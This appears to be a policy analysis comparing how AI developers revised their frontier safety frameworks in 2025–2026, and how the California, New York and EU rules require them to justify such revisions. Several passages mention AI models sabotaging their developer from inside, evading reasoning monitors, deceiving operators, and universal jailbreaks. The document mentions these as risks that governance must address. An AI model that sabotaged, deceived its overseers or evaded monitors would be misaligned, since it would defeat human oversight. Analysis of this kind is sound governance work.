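| Fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | At least ASL-3 security, with higher security expected | ASL-3 security, and a written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels | Mixed |
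| Dramatically accelerating AI progress | At least ASL-3 security, with higher security expected | At least ASL-4 security | Stronger |

Clarity is a good reason to split the research threshold. The old text set the same minimum for an AI that can do a junior employee's job and for one that can fit two years of progress into one year, though the first is much less dangerous.

The new weapons threshold adds an obligation, so "clarifies" understates the change. Anthropic also had a better reason for adding the threshold than the one it gave. Before releasing a model under ASL-3 safeguards, the company had to show that the model didn't need ASL-4, and until March it had no higher weapons threshold to compare a model with. Less than eight weeks later, Anthropic (2025) made that comparison for Opus 4 and reported that the model was "substantially below our ASL-4 thresholds". The company had not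 yet written the ASL-4 safeguards, which it planned to describe in a future update.

The changelog is less clear about the changes to the entry-level researcher threshold. Anthropic had previously said it expected to require a written case on misaligned goals. It now promised to require one, but it dropped its expectation of security above ASL-3. It described both changes as "additional detail on the corresponding Required Safeguards", which only partly disclosed them. Dropping the security expectation mattered more after May, when Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to achieve.

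Anthropic also deleted a phrase about measurement without mentioning it. The 2024 threshold, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces, was the ability to replace a junior researcher "as assessed by performance on representative tasks". Clarity doesn't explain this cut, because only that phrase indicated how Anthropic would apply the threshold. For Opus 4, the company relied partly on a survey of its own researchers, who all agreed that the model did not meet the threshold. By February 2026, Anthropic was writing that ruling out that a model had reached it required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

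### The promise to define the next level in advance

The other item in the March changelog concerns the 2023 promise to define each safety level before building models that reached the level below it. Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" this commitment and would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

This announcement came late, because version 2.0 had already loosened the promise without a changelog entry. Anyone who relied on the changelogs would have thought the original promise was in force until March 2025. Anthropic then reported its removal only in the policy document. The online summary of version 2.1 describes the replacement but not the promise it replaced.

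Anthropic explained that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so keeping the old promise would add needless complexity. The new thresholds support this. AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security and AI R&D-5 requires at least ASL-4, so "the next level" no longer has an obvious meaning.

But Anthropic could have addressed this by rewording the promise without giving up its substance. For example, it could have promised, without referring to levels, not to train a model past one weapons threshold until it had published tests for the next. The replacement is looser because Anthropic will add any new thresholds "in parallel with" upgrading a model's safeguards, by which time the model already exists. Version 2.1 does require the company to describe the safeguards for each threshold before it trains or deploys a model that reaches it, but that rule covers only thresholds already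 on the list and doesn't require warning tests.

### Version 2.2 and employees with access to the weights

Version 2.2 changed one footnote. Under the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and the policy lists these attackers. Both versions include "internal employees" in the list, with a footnote that limits the term's meaning.

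| | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Meaning of "sophisticated" | Not defined | Anyone with standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can ask for temporary access |
| Further improvements | Part of "our ASL-4 preparations" | Part of "ongoing preparations for higher security levels" |

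The new definition classes employees as sophisticated or basic by their access rather than their skill. Even a careless engineer counts as sophisticated if they can log in to the right machines, while a skilled hacker in the accounts department counts as basic. This materially weakens the standard, which no longer requires protection against the employees best placed to steal a model, even if they act alone and for money.

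Excluding all state-compromised insiders was a smaller change. The main text of both versions already excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, including through "insider compromise", so this part of the edit mostly removed an inconsistency.

Anthropic announced the narrower scope plainly and gave a separate argument for each kind of danger. For weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's protections) was more likely to cause this than theft, and that the "relatively small number of employees" able to steal a model made little difference. For AI research, it thought the main danger was that a model would sabotage the company from inside, which could happen without anyone stealing it.

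Unlike most of the explanations in OpenAI's April changelog, these reasons address the clause that changed and would lead a reader to expect a looser one. The weapons argument is still incomplete. The number of potential thieves matters less than what happens after a theft, since one employee could give a stolen model to any number of people. In its report on the new safeguards, Anthropic wrote that stolen weights could give malicious actors the "persistent and unfettered access" central to its threat model. If theft matters enough to justify defending against criminal gangs, the company needed to explain why theft by its own engineers matters so much less. It didn't say whether it trusts them more or finds them much more expensive to stop, either of which would be a sensible reason.

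Anthropic's protections went further than the clause. Any employee who needed the weights had to use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. Anthropic also said it would keep improving its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats". It could have written the two-person rule into the footnote as a minimum for privileged staff, which would have preserved some protection without requiring the company to stop every determined insider. In 2026 Anthropic brought insider threats back into scope, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

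### What critics inferred from the date

The day after the launch, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025), he argued that the timing suggested the company had been out of compliance. He asked why Anthropic would change the standard eight days before the release if its security already met the old one.

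His argument depends on when the standard began to apply. Anthropic presented the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, because it had not established that Opus 4 needed them. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had "proactively decided" to launch the model with them. But under the policy, Anthropic must treat a model as over a threshold unless it can show otherwise, and it could not do so for Opus 4. In one trial, participants who drafted plans to acquire biological weapons with the model's help scored 63%, and those with only basic internet resources scored 25%, each with a margin of 13 points. The safeguards therefore became compulsory once Anthropic concluded that it could not show Opus 4 was below the threshold. If it reached that conclusion before May 14, the old footnote applied.

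Greenblatt acknowledged that Anthropic might have complied with its policy. It might have used temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep, which the policy allowed. It might have kept the weights only in secure storage until the new version took effect. Or it might have made its decision about Opus 4 after May 14, though he hoped it hadn't left such an important decision to the last eight days.

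Greenblatt also disputed the edit on its merits. Anthropic had called the revision minor, but it did not define "systems that process model weights", and he guessed that the phrase might cover a large share of the technical staff. Organised criminals, who remain in scope, often break in by taking over an employee's account. Two-person approval helps against this because one stolen account is no longer enough. His objection was stronger for AI research than for weapons, where he had some sympathy with Anthropic's view. A rival that stole a model able to automate junior researchers could speed up its own work, and ASL-3 would be the only security required until AI was dramatically accelerating progress. Opus 4 was not yet that capable, and Greenblatt didn't think somewhat lower security for this model was a big problem.

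### The reply that the scope had been unclear

In a later dispute over whether people at Anthropic's cloud providers could steal its models, an Anthropic employee said the May update "makes clear" that this threat was out of scope. On this view, the old footnote had left the scope unclear.

The old wording partly supports this reply. Anthropic had promised to mitigate "most" insider risk and had excluded one very narrow group, without saying what it was committing to for everyone in between. In the May changelog, it wrote that only that group had been "explicitly excluded" before, which could mean that others were excluded implicitly. But a reader of the old text would have been unlikely to guess that the exclusion covered every employee with access to the relevant machines. The edit both clarified and narrowed the commitment's scope, and Anthropic describes it in the changelog as an exclusion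 rather than a clarification.

The new definition did not end the confusion either. In the same dispute, an Anthropic employee thought the company still had to defend against cloud workers who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. The critic thought these workers were out of scope because the footnote refers to access to systems and does not mention authorisation.

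### How much the timing can show

The dates make routine tidying a poor explanation for the footnote change. Anthropic revised the policy on March 31 but left the footnote unchanged, then issued a new version 44 days later to change it rather than wait for a larger revision. It was about to apply the ASL-3 standard for the first time, so it probably wanted the new wording in place before the launch.

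The date of the edit does little to show why Anthropic wanted the new wording, because several explanations are consistent with a change shortly before the release. Anthropic's security may have fallen short of the old standard, as Greenblatt suspected. Teams also often find vague or excessive requirements when they first apply a rule, and Anthropic may have wanted to correct these before the rule took effect. Or the company may have finished analysing the threats that spring and concluded that the protection was unnecessary.

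Other details of the launch are equally ambiguous. Anthropic reported that outside audits of its initial ASL-3 design had led to important suggestions for improvement, and that it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. About 5.2% of its employees worked on security, just inside the 5–10% the standard anticipated. A company in this position might well have had trouble meeting a stricter rule on insiders, but none of these facts directly concerns that rule. Better evidence would be an assessment of Anthropic's security against the old footnote, and the date Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3.

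The timing also has no bearing on whether the stated reason is sound. If theft by employees adds little to the risk from weapons, a launch eight days later doesn't change that.

### What the redline added

Anthropic's first redline, for version 2.2, shows the old and new wording of the footnote together, so readers don't have to search a policy of about twenty pages to find the change. Greenblatt praised Anthropic for explaining its changes and making them easy to see, but one of his readers couldn't find the marked-up copy until someone pointed out the link labelled "redline".

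A redline also shows a small edit that Anthropic left out of its changelog. The company replaced "our ASL-4 preparations" with "ongoing preparations for higher security levels". The new phrase is vaguer because it no longer ties better protection against insiders to a particular stage. None of Anthropic's reasons for the narrower scope explains this change.

But readers of version 2.2 still had to work out for themselves that the definition of "sophisticated" was the most important part of the footnote, and they had to look in the changelog for Anthropic's reasons. A redline marks only changed words, so "internal employees" is unmarked in the list of attackers, even though the phrase now covers fewer people.

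## 2025: Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI revise with short explanations or none

Anthropic published its May 2025 revision with a marked-up copy and a reason for the changed footnote. Three other developers changed their frameworks that year and gave readers much less information about the changes. Google DeepMind wrote a blog post, Meta replaced a file without changing its version number, and xAI published new texts with no explanation.

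### What Google DeepMind "sharpened"

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) in February and replaced it in September with version 3.0 (2025), which gives the dates of the earlier versions but does not list what changed. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained the revision in a post on the company's website, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. They wrote that the company had "sharpened" its Critical Capability Levels, its name for capability thresholds, "specifically to identify the critical threats" that call for the strictest governance. They also cited lessons from using earlier versions, but did not describe any.

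"Sharpened" could mean that the definitions became more precise, or that they now single out the worst dangers. The post supports the second meaning, but many readers would expect the first as well.

| Ability | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating AI research | The model "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | The model "has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially from "historical rates" | Weaker |
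| Automating AI research | The model can fully automate the research pipeline at a competitive cost | The model can fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Unclear |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model significantly helps a poorly resourced actor with scientific protocols, which substantially increases the actor's ability to cause mass casualties | The model helps actors with low to medium resources in "reference scenarios", which adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Mixed |
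| Cyberattacks | The model drastically cuts the cost of attacking poorly defended organisations, or cuts the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Mixed |

The threshold for accelerating AI research lost both its figure and its dates. Dropping the figure arguably changed no promise, because "e.g. 2x" was only an example. But the dates fixed the pace of progress against which staff would measure an acceleration. Without them, "historical rates" could refer to any period. If progress speeds up one year, that year becomes part of the history for the next, and a model would then have to cause a larger acceleration to reach the threshold. Zhu codes the edit as a weakening that the company only partly announced, because its post mentions the definitions but not that this one became looser.

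Google DeepMind also deleted the word "can", so the threshold now describes an acceleration that has already happened. The company explains that it would look at its own progress because it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research, which makes events inside the company good evidence of what a model can do. This explanation supports considering that evidence too, but doesn't justify leaving out models that could accelerate research and haven't yet done so. The deletion may make little difference in practice, because staff have to determine whether a model "has met or will meet" a threshold.

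Google DeepMind loosened its cyber thresholds in some ways and tightened them in another. It dropped the separate threshold for attacks on poorly defended organisations. In version 2.0, it had noted that people with limited expertise could already carry out such attacks. Dropping this threshold fits the aim of singling out the worst threats, but that aim doesn't explain why the threshold for high-impact attacks lost its tenfold measure. The post also omits an improvement that makes the high-impact threshold easier to reach. Staff now compare a model with having no generative AI, instead of with the AI tools of 2024, so help that the 2024 tools already gave counts towards the threshold.

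For weapons, the framework now covers more people because it includes actors with medium resources. But it doesn't describe the "reference scenarios". Google DeepMind writes that it has developed specific scenarios for each area of risk, so its staff may well have a more precise test than before, even though the published one is vaguer. It could have published more, since Meta (2025) briefly describes every threat scenario in its own framework and withholds only the detailed steps.

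The word "sharpened" is fairest for the threshold on automating AI research. The old phrase, "the AI R&D pipeline", was vague, and the new wording names research teams at Google, so staff know where to look. But "any team" could mean a single team or every team, and a model might reach the threshold under the first reading long before it does under the second.

In February, Google DeepMind had listed "greater precision in risk modeling" among its aims for future versions, but the published definitions mostly became less precise, apart from the automation threshold. News coverage did not make this clear. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the refinements were designed to separate routine concerns clearly from the most consequential threats, which is close to the company's own description.

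### Safety cases, councils and pauses

A safety case is a written argument, in a form others can assess, that a developer has reduced a model's severe risks to an appropriate level. Under version 2.0, Google DeepMind needed an approved safety case only before general availability (a public release without significant restrictions on users). Version 3.0 requires one before any external deployment of a model that has reached a misuse or AI research threshold. For an AI research threshold, it also requires one before large-scale use of the model inside Google. Flynn and colleagues announced the extension to internal use but didn't mention that the rule now also covers limited external releases.

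Google DeepMind weakened its commitment to update safety cases after a model's release. In version 2.0, published in February, it wrote that each safety case "will be updated" using red-teaming results and changes in its understanding of the threats. In version 3.0, published in September, it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", which means watching how people use a released model. Version 2.0 also listed what reviews of the safeguards should draw on, including misuse attempts, continued testing and monitoring statistics. Version 3.0 has no such list, though it sends material updates of a safety case back for review.

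Google DeepMind doesn't mention any of this in its post, so the only stated reason that could apply is the general one about lessons learned. Perhaps staff found that routine updates took time and rarely changed a conclusion. If so, Google DeepMind could have promised to update a safety case whenever monitoring turned up something material, which would save the same effort without making the update optional.

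Version 3.0 no longer requires anyone to approve the response plan for a model nearing a threshold, and it no longer names any governance bodies. Version 2.0 required that approval and listed three bodies that might give it: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The names followed "such as", so the company was already free to use a different body. It had never named the body that would review safety cases, and Version 3.0 gives that review to "the appropriate governance function".

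Google DeepMind did not cite reorganisations as a reason for removing the names of the responsible bodies. Such names can go out of date, but the company could have kept a current list on its website. Without names, an outsider can't ask a particular council whether it approved a plan, or learn whether the people who review a model are also responsible for launching it.

Google DeepMind also removed a sentence from version 2.0 that allowed for a response plan putting deployment or further development "on hold" until the company could apply adequate protections. The sentence used "may", so it did not promise a pause. Under version 3.0, the company still cannot deploy a model over a threshold until reviewers accept its safety case. For further development, version 3.0 gives examples of when the risk would be acceptable, so readers have to infer that the company might stop in other cases.

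### Risk relative to other companies' models

Version 3.0 allows staff to consider the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models when they judge whether a model's own safeguards are sufficient for release. Google DeepMind reasons that if a similarly capable model is already public with few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. Stelling and colleagues count this as a new allowance and write that version 2.0 "contained no such provision".

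That is correct for deployment decisions, but version 2.0 already had exceptions elsewhere that depended on competitors. Google DeepMind could adjust the recommended level of security against theft if a model was no more capable than other widely available models. It also wrote in the introduction that its adoption of the whole framework "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar protocols. The company deleted that sentence in September, removing a much broader exception than the one it added.

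The security clause became looser, though. In February, the comparison with other models counted only if they had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks", which gave some evidence that the ability was not very harmful. In September, the other models only needed to have weaker security, so a competitor's poor security can justify lower security at Google even if the competitor's model has already done damage. Version 3.0 also treats security as adequate if it matches or exceeds what other companies apply to similar models.

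The argument about marginal risk explains the deployment clause well. The clause covers only models that are already public, and it applies to misuse, where a malicious person could use the other model instead. Staff may not use it to justify weaker safeguards against the dangers of AI research. But Google DeepMind adopted none of the conditions that OpenAI had attached to its own marginal-risk clause, such as announcing an adjustment, so it could weaken its safeguards on these grounds without anyone outside the company knowing.

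Flynn and colleagues don't mention competitors. They write that the framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity", but a risk doesn't become less severe because another company also poses it.

### What Google DeepMind added

The most prominent addition is a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to add expected harm at severe scale. Flynn and colleagues explained that the threshold puts into practice the company's research on how generative AI manipulates people. This reason is specific and explains why the company would add a threshold.

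OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework five months earlier, partly because it thought many of the risks needed a response from society. Google DeepMind made a similar argument, that harm from manipulation develops more slowly and that social defences against large-scale misuse are viable, but used it to justify a moderate level of security instead of dropping the category. The company calls the threshold exploratory and may change it substantially.

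The post doesn't mention two other additions. Google DeepMind will now update the framework at least once a year, where it had promised only periodic reviews, and it will assess whether it has followed its own rules. The wording closely follows the European Union's Code of Practice, so alignment with the Code would have been a good explanation. The company had also intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". Instead, it will now conduct a risk assessment for the first external deployment of every new frontier model, and for later versions whose abilities have materially increased.

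The post is less accurate about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its operators don't share. Flynn and colleagues wrote that the company had "expanded" its framework to cover it. The company did add safety cases for internal use, but it weakened the older section on models that might deceive their operators. In February, Google DeepMind believed that automatically monitoring a model's written reasoning was "an effective mitigation" for the first of two danger levels. In September, it called monitoring "one possible mitigation" and labelled the section "illustrative only". It also cut a passage recommending that developers test their monitors against models trying to evade them. The company may have had good reasons to become less confident in monitoring, but readers of the post would think it had only added to this part of the framework.

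Zhu counts 32 material changes between the two versions, of which 17 weaken the policy, 7 strengthen it and 8 add new commitments. The company didn't fully announce any of the 17 weakening changes. It described its additions more openly but still left out several, so a wish to look good can't explain every omission. In April 2026 it added a section on version 3.1 to the same post.

### Meta replaces a file and keeps the number

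Meta published version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework* on February 3, 2025. By March 28, the company had replaced it with a different file, also labelled version 1.1, without publishing any account of the change.

The Internet Archive's dated copies of web pages and files reveal such replacements because they preserve what was previously at the same address. Zhu computed a hash for each file, a short code derived from its contents. If two files have the same name but different hashes, their contents differ. Even a trivial change, such as repairing a broken character, produces a new hash, so Zhu then extracted and compared the text. This method can miss versions that nobody archived, and it can't always identify the exact day of a replacement.

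Zhu found that seven developers had replaced a total of nine files without changing their labels. Most of the differences were corrected links, spelling or punctuation. Only Meta's file had material changes, of which there were two.

The first change narrowed which models the framework covers. The February text applied to Meta's most advanced models if they "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models in existence. Meta deleted "match or", so the framework no longer covers a model that only equals the best existing one. This matters especially for a company that publishes model weights. Another company might offer an equally capable model behind safeguards, but people who download Meta's weights may be able to remove the safeguards.

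The other edit changed the trigger for withholding a model. Meta had promised not to release a model that gave significant help towards "a catastrophic outcome", such as the spread of biological weapons. The new trigger is significant help towards "a threat scenario", Meta's term for an essential part of the path to a catastrophe, such as a small group learning to carry out complex laboratory procedures. This is stricter where a model helps with that part without bringing the whole catastrophe much closer, but looser where a model helps someone reach the same outcome by a route that isn't on Meta's fixed list of scenarios.

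Both edits were plausibly copy-editing to fix inconsistencies in the February text. Its glossary already defined frontier AI as models that "exceed" existing capabilities, and its table of risk levels already used "threat scenario" for the same trigger. The replacement also standardised the spelling and changed "internal deployment" to "closed deployment", the term in the glossary.

Consistency fully explains the second edit, since most of the document already used the new wording, but it only partly explains the first. Meta could just as well have removed that contradiction by adding "match or" to the glossary, but it chose the reading that covered fewer models. A new version number and one sentence of explanation would have taken very little effort. Without them, two people could both cite version 1.1 correctly and disagree about whether it covers a given model.

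### xAI's unexplained revisions

xAI published a draft framework on February 10, 2025, and a slightly different draft ten days later, which METR cites in the March 2025 edition of its overview. The final text followed on August 20 and a revised one on December 30. Zhu found no changelog, post or statement for any of these changes.

The August text differs most from what came before. Zhu counts 34 material changes to the February draft, of which 17 were weakenings, 10 were strengthenings and 7 were new commitments. Stelling and colleagues describe the main weakenings:

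| Subject | February 2025 draft | August 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Testing of safeguards | External red teams would test them | No commitment to external testing |
| Access for outsiders | "Qualified" red teams | xAI "may also provide" unredacted versions of its publications to "vetted and qualified" red teams or to government agencies |
| Emergencies | xAI would notify law enforcement "immediately" | xAI "may notify" law enforcement |

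Red teams that read an unredacted report can check the company's reasoning, but they learn only about the attacks the company tried, and outside testers might try others. Zhu treats the offer of documents as a separate promise, not a replacement for the tests. In Zhu's coding, another sentence keeps the promise to test safeguards but weakens it, because xAI changed who does the testing.

xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. In July, between the two texts, it had released its model Grok 4. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's results on tests of cyber abilities exceeded the thresholds in the draft. This order of events invites a suspicion like the one about Anthropic's footnote in May, that xAI removed the limits because its model had passed them. Another possibility is that xAI had come to think the tests measured the wrong thing. Anthropic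 at least published an argument that critics could examine, whereas xAI left nothing to weigh against the dates.

The February text was a draft, and people expect drafts to change, so it is unfair to treat every difference as a broken promise. An explanation is still useful, because companies usually publish drafts for comment, and those who commented would want to know why the final text was weaker.

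Two days after publishing the August text, xAI replaced the file with a version that differed only in removing "AISI" from a list of organisations that had helped identify topics for its biological-weapons filter. Zhu does not count this as a material change, because it altered a statement about the past rather than a commitment.

The December revision was smaller and mostly made the framework stricter. Zhu counts nine material changes, of which one weakened the framework, three strengthened it and five added new commitments. The framework still required a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK. xAI published the text two days before California's law on safety frameworks took effect, so it may have made some of the additions to comply. xAI gave no reason for the changes, even though most of them would have reflected well on it.

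### How the revisions affected SaferAI's scores

The nonprofit SaferAI, which had criticised Anthropic's 2024 revision, was conducting a larger assessment when Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if it didn't mention the subject, to 100%. One or two researchers gave the first scores and two others reviewed them all.

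The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, while Google DeepMind scored 20% and xAI 16%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an ambitious standard, so a low score means that a company falls short of established industries, but does not by itself show that the company is careless.

Because the two companies revised during the study, the researchers could apply the same criteria to the old and new texts. Google DeepMind lost marks for:

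- how precisely it defines its thresholds and the level of risk it will accept;
- how it checks that safeguards still work;
- which bodies advise and challenge its managers.

xAI lost marks for outside checks on its tests and safeguards, for the role of external auditors, for its procedures in an emergency and for sharing information with others. The study reports only that these scores fell, not by how much, so it can't show whether either framework became worse overall. The comparison also lists only weakenings. Elsewhere in the study, Google DeepMind gets credit as the only developer to cover all four of the recommended areas of risk, one of which is manipulation.

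The method gives higher scores to specific and binding language, so "will" scores higher than "may", and a threshold with a number scores higher than one without. This makes it useful for studying what outsiders can hold a company to. It is less useful for showing whether a company has become safer, because a badly chosen number can score well, and a company that replaces that number with sound judgment may lose marks.

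Stelling and colleagues conclude that some developers weakened their commitments "without clear justification". This is clearly true of xAI, which gave no reasons. Google DeepMind did publish reasons, but mostly for its additions. It offered at most one word, "sharpened", to explain the weakenings that lowered its score.

The researchers caution that a company might strengthen its internal practice while simplifying its public document, or do the reverse, and that some edits may correct badly set promises. Practice can also fall short of a promise that is still in the text. They point out that xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

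## From January 2026: laws that require developers to explain a revision

No American law required xAI to explain its revisions in 2025. Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a reason when they materially change their safety frameworks. The European Union's Code of Practice has a similar rule for companies that sign it, and New York will have one from January 2027. A developer could probably satisfy any of these rules with a sentence or two. OpenAI and Anthropic have written separate documents to meet them, so the rules may not apply to the policies that critics have been comparing since 2024.

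### California and New York

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer that makes "a material modification" to its framework to publish the new text and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. The developer doesn't have to give notice beforehand or get approval, so it could follow a changed rule for up to a month before the public learned of it.

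California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a large developer that fails to publish a required document or to follow its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The amendments aligned the law with California's and will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's sentence on modifications word for word, except that it spells out "thirty". Both states count a developer as large if it had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to Morrison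 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's Attorney General will be able to seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the original act. The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules and might use it to specify what a justification must contain.

Neither state defines "material modification", a gap that DLA Piper (2025) pointed out in California's law. Zhu's test applies to each commitment separately, so Microsoft's longer review interval counts as a material change under it. But the state laws refer to modifying the framework as a whole, and a developer could argue that lengthening one interval doesn't materially modify it.

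California requires developers to describe how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new safety report, but not how they decide that their framework has changed enough to need a justification. Each developer therefore makes the second decision privately, and the Attorney General would have to challenge it in court.

### The European Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is stricter in some ways. Signatories must write a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated" for "any update", material or not, and add a version number and date. They must also give the AI Office, which supervises such models for the Commission, access to the unredacted text within five business days of approving the update internally. The assessment required every twelve months can lead to further updates, which also need changelogs.

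The Code requires much less disclosure to the public. Signatories must publish only a summarised version of the framework and its updates, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A detailed changelog sent to the AI Office could therefore remain unpublished.

Joining the Code is voluntary, and a company may show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Those powers include demanding information and recalling models. Article 101 of the act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because these fines are for breaches of the act, a poor changelog would matter mainly as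 evidence of a breach.

No authority appears to have taken public enforcement action over a framework revision so far. A possible test case in California is the framework xAI published on June 30, 2026, for which Zhu found no explanation. To bring a case, the Attorney General would have to show that the changes were material, a term the law does not define, and that xAI had not published a justification anywhere.

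### Saying why and saying what

Suppose a developer revises its framework to run safety tests every six months instead of every three, and to stop using outside testers. An enumeration would list both changes, while a justification would give the developer's reasons for them.

| Rule | Shortest account that would probably comply | What a reader could learn from the account |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | "We revised our framework to reflect what we have learned about testing." | The revision has something to do with testing |
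| European Code | "Version 2.1, March 3. We updated the testing section in light of experience." | The testing section changed on a certain date |
| An enumeration, which no law requires | "Testing interval: three months to six (weaker). Outside testing: removed (weaker)." | Both changes and their direction |

The developer would also have to publish the new text under the two state laws and send it to the AI Office in Europe. None of the rules requires the developer to show the old text beside the new.

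The state laws could be read more strictly. A company can hardly justify a change without identifying it, and if the longer interval and the loss of outside testers are two material modifications, each needs its own justification. But California's law requires developers who redact their frameworks to describe "the character and justification of the redaction", while for a modification it requires only the justification. This suggests that the legislature chose not to require a description of modifications.

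The European wording is more demanding, because explaining "how" the framework changed could mean stating exactly what changed. The Code also directs signatories to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce risk, and a vague changelog doesn't serve that purpose. Still, even a line as vague as Microsoft's about its "update cadence" gives some account of both how the framework changed and why.

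California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company might break this rule if it removed a safety commitment and said the change strengthened its policy. It would be much harder to catch a company that gave a true reason for its revision but didn't mention an awkward clause it had changed.

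Zhu argues that lawmakers required the wrong kind of account. Zhu found no fall in unannounced changes after California's law took effect, but examined only a handful of revisions. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and state whether it weakens or strengthens the policy, and would accept a redline instead. A redline is easy to produce and hard to manipulate, but it doesn't state whether a change weakens the policy, so it would meet only part of the proposal's aim. A written list would be more useful to readers, but companies would have to label their own changes as weaker, and many edits are weaker in one respect and stronger in another.

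An enumeration would not replace a justification either, because readers would then have no stated reason to test.

### Two frameworks at each company

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same title as Microsoft's policy. In the document, OpenAI describes it as its framework under California law and the public summary of its framework under the European Code. The Preparedness Framework also remains in force. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older policy "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

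OpenAI says it keeps both documents because its own policy may use different definitions from the law. The definitions do differ, since the new document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. It also covers harmful manipulation, including election interference, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework thirteen months earlier. However, OpenAI sets no levels of manipulative ability that would trigger safeguards. It calls its approach exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may be a better remedy than testing beforehand.

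Anthropic had made a similar division in December 2025, when it published its Frontier Compliance Framework. It said the framework would cover SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy", even where it exceeded or otherwise differed from the law. Anthropic repeated this in a July 2026 overview of its voluntary commitments.

Developers can use a single document for both the European Code and California's law. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, draws on both and has a section for a changelog.

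A reasonable argument for the division, which neither company makes in its announcement, is that California can fine a developer for breaking a promise in its statutory framework. A cautious lawyer would therefore keep ambitious or experimental promises out of that framework, and the company could make them in a separate voluntary policy. The drawback is that the promises that go furthest beyond the law's requirements then have the least legal protection.

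### Does a change to the older policy need a legal justification?

New York defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework both fit this definition. On a broad reading, a company can't exempt a policy from the law by calling it voluntary, and would have to justify material changes to either document.

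The narrower reading fits the wording better. Both states require a developer to publish "a frontier AI framework" and then regulate changes to "its" framework, in the singular. They don't require the developer to put all its safety policies in that framework. On this reading, OpenAI could delete its promise to halt development of a model with Critical capability without giving the justification the laws require, because that promise is in the Preparedness Framework and has no explicit counterpart in the new document.

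Even so, some changes to the older policy would have legal consequences. The statutory framework has to describe how the developer approaches thresholds, safeguards and release decisions, and OpenAI promises to keep its document up to date with its "policies and procedures". That document's upper two tiers for biological weapons and cyberattacks closely follow the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI raised one of those thresholds, it would have to revise the statutory framework too, and justify the revision if it was material.

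The laws don't settle whether a developer modifies its statutory framework by changing a document that the framework only refers to. OpenAI's statutory framework, for example, refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who approves releases. OpenAI could change the arrangements described in that appendix by editing it, without altering the statutory framework.

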